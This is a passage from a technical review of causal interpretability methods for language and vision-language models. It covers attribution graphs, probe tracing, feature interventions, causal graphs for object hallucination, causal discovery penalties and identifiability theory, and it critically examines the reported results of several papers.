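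Transcoders did have features for particular two-word phrases in about 76% of the cases tested, while neurons had almost none. Some transcoder features also combined a few neurons into a cleaner concept such as "red". It is uncertain whether the model itself uses these concepts as units. The study compared responses only to infinitesimal changes, so large interventions could give a different result.

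The tests also used mostly English text, so they don't show how well the public Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 3 4B describe image tokens. Reusing those transcoders on photographs would first require measuring the reconstruction error at the image positions separately, because a low average could come from the text. Neuron features were rare in the early layers, and if this also holds for images, the part of the graph closest to the image may be the least reliable.

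### Tracing a probe's score

An attribution graph usually explains why the model preferred a certain next word. This misses information that the model represents but doesn't put into words. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, from August 2026, describes Concept-Targeted Attribution, which traces the score of a linear probe instead. If the probe's direction is $\theta$, the last edge becomes

$$A_{s\to\text{probe}} = a_s\; d_s^\top\, J\;\theta$$

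The rest of the graph stays the same. When a sentence in a neutral report quotes an insult, the graph can show which features make the toxicity detectable, even if the model's next word is harmless.

The researchers used two text-only models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each prompt, they built one graph for the probe and one for the next word. They then ablated the features that appeared in only one graph or in both. Each cell gives the probe's score after the ablation and, in brackets, how often the next word changed.

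| Features ablated | Gemma, toxicity | Gemma, truthfulness | Llama, toxicity | Llama, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.52 | 41.87 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.28 (0%) | 29.84 (25%) | −0.10 (0%) | 0.11 (0%) |
| Only in the next word's graph | 101.82 (100%) | 41.84 (100%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.09 (100%) |
| In both graphs | 36.50 (38%) | 2.93 (67%) | 0.67 (78%) | 0.08 (17%) |

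For toxicity, this is a double dissociation, since one ablation lowers the score without changing the word and the other changes the word but not the score. The result is partly due to how the features were selected, because a feature is exclusive to the probe's graph only if the method found it had little influence on the next word. The ablations therefore test whether the arrows the method leaves out are really weak.

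The toxicity results matched the graphs, but the truthfulness results did not always match. In Gemma, removing features that were supposedly irrelevant to the next word still changed that word a quarter of the time, so the graphs were missing some arrows. In Llama, removing the features found only in the truthfulness probe's graph didn't lower the probe's score.

The method would suit the example of the six-fingered hand. A researcher could train a probe for the number of fingers and trace its score to find out which features, if any, carry the count. They could do this regardless of the number the model gives in its answer. As with any probe, a separate intervention would be needed to show that the model uses the count.

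### Does the graph explain the original model?

Šekrst and Geld object that an attribution graph primarily explains the substitute model. Researchers accept a transcoder because its outputs match the original's, but its interpretable parts might not correspond to anything in the original model. Šekrst and Geld compare this to biologists drawing conclusions about one organism from experiments on another.

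The best reply is to test the graph's predictions on the original model. Šekrst and Geld discuss an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a text model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph included a Texas feature as an intermediate step to the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and inserted one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". Such predictions would tend to fail if the substitute misrepresented the original computation. Šekrst and Geld accept that this test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the features used for the intervention still come from the transcoder. The Mars and Earth swap in Gemma was run on the substitute, so it didn't test the graph's predictions on the original model.

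#### Swaps with controls

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran a large version of the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2-2B, another text-only model. They grouped features automatically by comparing their activations across several related prompts. One feature, for example, was most active on "is" in the original prompt. The other prompts showed that it was active on whatever word came before "capital", so Birardi and Paulo labelled it as promoting "capital".

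They then suppressed the groups for one entity and amplified the groups for another, while letting attention change. The table shows how often the model's continuation switched to the intended answer. The controls used random features from the same layers, or the most influential features in the graph regardless of their labels.

| Question | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
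|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These are best-case rates, because the program tried seven combinations of groups for each pair and searched for a strength that worked. It also searched over strengths for the controls, so the differences are still informative. The poor results in the last column show that a large influence in the graph isn't enough by itself to identify which features to change. Most of the useful information came from the labels, which were made by comparing prompts.

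#### Interventions on an image generator

Mazur and colleagues ran the most careful tests on images. When they intervened on a feature in FLUX, they replaced only the MLP containing that feature with a transcoder and left the rest of the model unchanged. Annotators judged the resulting pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them.

FLUX.1[schnell] generates an image by removing noise in four steps. In the graphs for image features, the text's share of the influence fell from 90% at the first step to 5% at the last. Changes to text features should therefore matter mainly in the early steps. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72% of images when done in the first two steps, and from none when done in the last two.

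A graph for a cat feature also contained a feature that was active on the word "dog" and had negative edges to cat features. Suppressing only the dog features turned a dog into a cat in 1 of 36 pictures, and inverting only the feature with negative edges never did. Doing both produced a cat in 13 of 36. The intervention strengths differed between conditions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of the inverted feature, but the combination would not have been apparent from a graph with only positive edges.

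The researchers used colours to test whether the graph is a better way to choose features than a method that needs less computation. FLUX tends to draw a red stop sign even when prompted for a white one. They suppressed the image feature for red, alone or together with three text features chosen by different rules, on eight prompts with 30 pictures each.

| Choice of the three text features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
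|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Chosen from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage over co-activation in producing the right colour was not statistically significant. The graph preserved the object better, although the difference was smaller when a vision-language model labelled the same pictures. So for this purpose, a simple correlation between activations was almost as good a guide as a graph that takes about 40 minutes to compute.

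The interventions were also extreme, since they multiplied each feature's activation by −80. At that strength, a feature can change the picture in ways that have little to do with its normal role. For a blue strawberry on a white plate, suppressing the features from the graph destroyed the strawberry in all 30 pictures.

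## Graphs assumed in advance or learned from activation statistics

Attribution graphs get their edges from a network's weights, even when part of the network has been replaced. Some researchers instead draw the edges by hand, based on how they think multimodal models go wrong, and others fit the edges to recorded activations. Both approaches avoid measuring each edge by intervention, but they have no built-in way to detect a wrong edge.

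### A hand-drawn graph of object hallucination

A model shown a table without chairs may describe chairs anyway, because tables and chairs usually appear together in its training data. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-LLaVA*, treat this as confounding. Their graph has a main chain

$$\text{image} \to \text{visual features} \to \text{image tokens} \to \text{hidden states} \to \text{word}$$

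with the text as another input to the hidden states. Two hidden confounders, one visual and one textual, represent the biases in the training data. Both have arrows to the hidden states and to the word, and the visual one also has arrows to the visual features and the image tokens.

The hidden states and the word therefore have common causes. The standard remedy is backdoor adjustment. If $z$ is the confounder, the ordinary and adjusted probabilities are

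$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z \mid X), \qquad P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z)$$

In an invented example, captions of photographs with a table mention chairs 90% of the time in dining rooms and 20% of the time elsewhere. Dining rooms make up 80% of the photographs with tables but only 30% of all photographs. Given a table, the ordinary probability that a caption mentions chairs is then 0.76, and the probability adjusted for room type is 0.41.

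Summing over every value of $z$ would take too much computation, so Hu and colleagues first average $z$ and then compute the word probabilities once. This is a good approximation in the example, where it gives 0.42 if the logit is linear in $z$. But the average of $z$ is the same for every photograph, and they wanted a correction that depends on the input, so they built a dictionary with the average vector for each object category. The model attends to this dictionary, which gives each input its own weighted average.

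This undoes the adjustment, which was meant to replace $P(z \mid X)$ with $P(z)$. With weights that depend on the input, the example goes back to 80% dining rooms and the approximation gives 0.81. This leaves an extra attention layer over a dictionary of object vectors, which may be useful for other reasons.

The graph also doesn't describe the inside of a trained model. The final hidden state at the last position determines the probability of every next word, so no confounder can affect the word by another route. Setting that hidden state by intervention gives the same probabilities as observing it. Co-occurrence shaped the weights only during training. The graph may fairly explain why training captions mention chairs, which is closer to what Hu and colleagues wanted to correct.

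They trained LLaVA models with the new layer and tested them on two hallucination benchmarks. In POPE, the model must say whether an object is in a picture, and half the objects are absent. The absent objects are random, popular (common in the dataset) or adversarial (often found with objects in the picture). CHAIR checks captions for objects that are not in the picture. The table shows scores without and with the new layer.

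| Model | POPE, random | POPE, popular | POPE, adversarial | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7B | 71.70 → 72.72 | 67.15 → 67.92 | 67.21 → 67.48 | 33.0% → 30.9% |
| LLaVA, 13B | 78.60 → 79.54 | 74.09 → 75.21 | 70.07 → 70.81 | 30.3% → 28.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 87.34 → 88.18 | 86.13 → 86.65 | 84.21 → 84.55 | 52.1% → 51.4% |

All the scores improved, but the gain on POPE was smallest for adversarial objects in all three models. If the method worked by removing co-occurrence bias, we would expect the largest gain on those objects. In the 7B LLaVA model, the last-layer module, which the adjustment formula describes most directly, lowered the share of bad captions only from 33.0% to 32.7% when used alone.

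The ablations did not include a dictionary of random vectors, which would have shown whether the object vectors matter. The two LLaVA models with the new layer also used twice the standard batch size and half the standard learning rate in pretraining, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Direct effects of the image and the text

In *Treble Counterfactual VLMs*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025; not the team behind the causal-tracing study) draw another graph. The image $V$ and the text $T$ each affect the answer both directly and through fused knowledge $F$. The team blames the direct paths for hallucinations and tries to remove their natural direct effects.

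If $v$ is the real image, $v_*$ an altered one and $t$ the text, Pearl's definition requires the fusion to stay at its value for the altered image:

$$\mathrm{NDE}(V) = Y(t, v, F(t, v_*)) - Y(t, v_*, F(t, v_*))$$

The paper's formula has $F(t, v)$ in the first term, so the fusion changes with the image and the formula gives the total effect. In the earlier cup example, the total effect was 11 and the natural direct effect was 1. Correcting the formula wouldn't be enough, because the graph doesn't specify which activations make up $F$. In models like LLaVA, every layer of the language model can mix image and text, so there is no obvious place to hold the fusion fixed.

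In practice, the method measures changes in hidden vectors instead of changes in the answer. For the image effect, Li and colleagues mask random parts of each photograph, average the resulting vectors and subtract the original vector. They do this for 50 photographs and keep the direction in which the differences vary most. For the text effect, they compare real captions with hallucinated ones written by a GPT model. For a third, cross-modal effect, they compare a black picture with no picture. They then multiply these directions by 0.9 and add them to the vectors in the image encoder and the language model.

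This method steers the model along three directions, and the graph had little influence on how they were computed. The published formula for text subtracts the real caption's vector from the hallucinated caption's and adds the result, which would seem to encourage hallucination. But the sign of a direction found this way is arbitrary, so the actual intervention may have pushed in the opposite direction.

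LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE rose from 83.49% to 89.10% for random objects and from 76.03% to 81.70% for adversarial ones. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions, its hallucination rate fell from 64.6% to 45.8%. When the directions came from 100 photographs instead of 50, the rate was 50.0%. The difference is only four questions and may be noise, but there is no sign that more data improved the estimate.

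### Why a better score does not confirm the graph

A better benchmark score supports an assumed graph only if the score would not have improved had the graph been wrong. Research on visual contrastive decoding, another method for reducing hallucinations, shows how easily this condition fails. The method runs the model again on a noisy copy of the picture and subtracts some of the resulting logits, on the theory that they reflect what the model would output without good visual evidence.

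In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found that the method mainly makes LLaVA-1.5-7B answer "yes" more often. On POPE questions with random objects in COCO photographs, the share of "yes" answers rose from 39.2% to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about GQA photographs, where the model already said "yes" too often, the share rose from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt gave gains comparable to those of contrastive decoding.

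More frequent "yes" answers alone can't explain the results of Li and colleagues. Their precision and recall on random objects imply that the share of "yes" answers rose from about 43% to 48%, but precision also rose, from 88.8% to 90.6%. The baseline's decoding method could explain both changes. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the unmodified model scored 87.1% when it always chose the more probable answer, and much lower when it sampled answers from its probabilities. The 83.49% baseline in *Treble Counterfactual VLMs* looks more like a result from sampling. If so, and if the test sets are comparable, the decoding method could account for about 3.6 of the 5.6 points gained.

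As a more direct control, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, replaced the supposed correction in three contrastive methods with random numbers of similar size. Hallucination scores in captions stayed the same or improved. They also tested whether visual contrastive decoding lowers the "yes" logit more for hallucinated objects than for real ones, and found an AUC of 0.523, where chance is 0.5. Neither study tested the two methods with drawn graphs, but the matching control for Li and colleagues' method would be random steering directions of equal length.

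Methods based on contradictory graphs have also scored well. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph in which biases affect the answer only through the model's attention to image and text. The graph from Hu and colleagues has arrows directly from the biases to the word. Yu and colleagues nevertheless report a 22.9% improvement on CHAIR. They did intervene on the attention weights and found that more attention to the image reduced hallucinations, but it also shortened the descriptions, leaving fewer chances to mention an absent object.

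*CausalGaze* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a graph whose nodes are a text model's tokens and whose edges are its attention weights, rather than with a few broad arrows. It then adjusts each edge using the gradient of a separate hallucination detector's loss. The adjusted edges show what the detector relies on, which may differ from what the language model relies on.

### A penalty against cycles

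Causal discovery algorithms infer a graph's arrows from data. Suppose a matrix $C$ holds the values of $M$ features on many inputs, with one row per input. In a linear model, each feature is a weighted sum of its parents plus an error. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the arrow from feature $i$ to feature $j$, then $C \approx CW$.

Least squares alone would draw arrows in both directions between most correlated features. To discourage this, the algorithm adds a penalty that is zero only when the graph has no cycles:

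$$h(W) = \mathrm{tr}\left(e^{W \circ W}\right) - M$$

The matrix $A = W \circ W$ contains the squared weights, which are never negative and so cannot cancel. Its exponential is $I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \dots$, and the diagonal of $A^k$ adds up the contributions of all routes that return to their starting point after $k$ arrows. A graph without cycles has no such routes, so only $I$ contributes to the trace of the exponential, which is exactly $M$.

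For two features joined by arrows in opposite directions, with weights $a$ and $b$, the penalty is $h = 2\cosh(ab) - 2$, or roughly $a^2b^2$. It is 0.063 when both weights are 0.5 and zero when either weight is zero. Because the penalty is smooth, gradient descent can adjust all the arrows at once instead of trying one graph after another.

### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, used this penalty on GPT-2 Medium, a text-only model with 24 layers. They took 300 prompts from each of three sets of reasoning questions and averaged the hidden states after layer 12 over all positions in a prompt. A sparse autoencoder turned each average into 256 features, of which 13 were active. For each set of questions, they kept the 64 most frequently active features and minimised

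$$\lVert C - CW \rVert^2 + 0.02\,\lVert W \rVert_1 + 0.05\,h(W)$$

where the middle term pushes weak weights towards zero. The three graphs had 226, 234 and 260 arrows, a density of 5.5% to 6.3%.

The cycle penalty ended at about 0.0005, which Meherab and colleagues treat as zero. Two features connected by weights of 0.15 in both directions would produce that value, and the evaluation counts any weight above 0.01 as an arrow, so the graphs may still contain cycles.

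#### The Causal Fidelity Score

To evaluate the graphs, the researchers set one feature to zero and calculate how much the linear model's predictions change for the features it points to. If $D_i$ is the set of those features, the average change is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j \in D_i} \big\lVert [CW]_{j}\ \text{with}\ c_i = 0\ -\ [CW]_{j} \big\rVert_1$$

The Causal Fidelity Score compares 20 features that have many outgoing arrows with 20 random ones:

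$$\mathrm{CFS} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{s=1}^{20} \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{central},s}}{\max(\Delta_{\text{random},s},\ 0.001)},\ 10\right)$$

The average score was 5.65 for the learned graphs, 3.38 for "ROME-style tracing", 2.48 for choosing the most strongly active features and 1.03 for random choice. The tracing baseline only ranks features by how much their activations vary, so it is not the causal tracing described earlier.

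This score involves no intervention on GPT-2. Setting $c_i$ to zero in the linear model changes the prediction for feature $j$ by exactly $c_iW_{ij}$, so $\Delta_i$ depends only on the recorded activations and the fitted weights. The same graph is used to choose the central features and to measure their effects, so a matrix $W$ with many false arrows could score just as well.

Meherab and colleagues note that many ratios reach the cap of 10 because the random feature often has no outgoing arrows, so they call the score a lower bound. But if half of the random features had no outgoing arrows, and the central features had only 1.3 times the effect of the other half, the score would be (10 + 1.3)/2 = 5.65. With the same share, comparing random features with each other should give at least 2.5. The reported random score of 1.03 is hard to reconcile with this, and it is identical to three decimal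 places for all three sets of questions.

The individual edges have not been tested, and there is reason to expect all of them to fail, because the autoencoder computes all 64 features in parallel from one averaged vector at a single layer. Changing a feature after layer 12 can affect layer 13 but not another feature after layer 12. The features do compete within the autoencoder, which keeps only 13 active, but GPT-2 has no such rule. The edges can at most describe which concepts tend to appear together in the prompts.

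A correlation graph can still help researchers choose what to test. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) links sparse features in different layers when they tend to be active together, then sets all the features in a connected group to zero while the model runs. The change in next-word probabilities shows whether the group affects the model's output, but not which of its edges are causal.

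### Deterministic activations and common causes

Causal discovery methods usually assume that every variable has its own random disturbance and that no unmeasured variable affects two measured ones. A network violates both assumptions. Its activations are fixed for a given photograph and question, and a single image patch can drive hundreds of features.

Let $x$ be 1 if a patch shows part of a cup and 0 otherwise, and suppose each value occurs in half of the photographs. $x$ determines two features, $f_1 = x$ and $f_2 = 2x$, which do not affect each other. The table shows how well each possible graph fits.

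| Graph | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No arrow | 2.5 |
| $f_1 \to f_2$ with weight 2 | 0.5 |
| $f_2 \to f_1$ with weight ½ | 2.0 |

If the penalty rules out using both arrows, the algorithm draws a false one from $f_1$ to $f_2$. Its direction also depends arbitrarily on the features' scale. If the first feature were $4x$ instead of $x$, the best arrow would run from $f_2$ to $f_1$, because explaining the larger feature reduces the squared error more.

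Adding the patch as a third variable doesn't solve the problem, because recorded activations still can't distinguish a common cause from a chain. The same was true of the two networks in the earlier example of correlated activations. Recorded activations could distinguish the two structures if each feature had some random variation of its own. An experimenter can add this variation by injecting noise into individual activations, but that means intervening on the model again.

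The cycle penalty is also mostly unnecessary for a network, because the architecture already fixes the direction of every arrow between layers. An algorithm could simply allow arrows only from earlier layers to later ones. It would still draw false arrows between features with a common cause, as it would in the example if $f_1$ came from layer 5 and $f_2$ from layer 10.

### What paired images and captions can identify

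Identifiability theory is about whether unlimited data would determine the hidden variables that produced it. Pairs of images and captions help identify these variables because some causes, such as the objects in the scene, affect both the image and the caption, while others, such as camera noise or writing style, affect only one.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, model an image as a function of all the semantic variables in a scene plus image-specific ones. The caption omits some semantic variables and randomly changes others. If the picture shows a large black cat and the caption calls it a red cat, the size is missing and the colour is wrong, so only the shape is reliable. Two encoders, $f_x$ for images and $f_t$ for text, then minimise

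$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_x(x) - f_t(t)\rVert_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(f_x(x)) + H(f_t(t))\big)$$

The first term makes matching images and captions similar. The entropies $H$ keep the encoders from mapping everything to the same point.

Cai and colleagues prove that at the minimum, the encoders' outputs depend only on the semantic variables that captions neither omit nor corrupt. Small changes in those variables almost always remain recoverable. This holds whatever causal relations exist among the semantic variables, but it has several conditions:

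- The hidden variables are continuous, and every combination in their range is possible.
- Smooth, invertible functions produce the images and captions from them.
- Caption errors occur at random, independently of the scene.
- The encoders are flexible enough, have one output for each reliable variable, and reach the global minimum with unlimited data.

The loss is also a simplified version of the one used to train models such as CLIP, and the two may have different minima.

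Even under these conditions, the guarantee covers the reliable variables only as a block. If object and colour are both reliable, one output could hold their sum and the other their difference, as with $L + R$ and $L - R$ in the earlier example. Two quite different scenes could also share a representation, because the guarantee is only local. The theorem does not recover any arrows between the variables.

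In simulations with independent variables, a regression on the encoders' outputs predicted the reliable variables almost perfectly and the omitted ones hardly at all. When the variables were correlated, some omitted ones became partly predictable. A probe could therefore detect a property that the encoder represents only through its correlation with others. Omission is common in practice. In LAION-400M, a large set of captioned web images, the average colour term appears in only 2.16% of captions, although many of the pictures would not contain that colour anyway.

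*Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) gives a similar block guarantee for the part of a scene that CLIP's image and text encoders share. In *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026) go further and prove that individual variables can be identified when each type of data depends on its own subset of them and these subsets partly overlap.

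These theorems are mainly relevant to choosing the nodes in a graph of a model's internals. They describe which facts about a scene an ideal encoder would preserve, and so which variables a researcher might hope to find in its output. The arrows in such theories connect causes in the world, such as an object's position and the colour of the light on it. A language model that receives the encoder's output may combine the same variables in a different order or ignore some of them.
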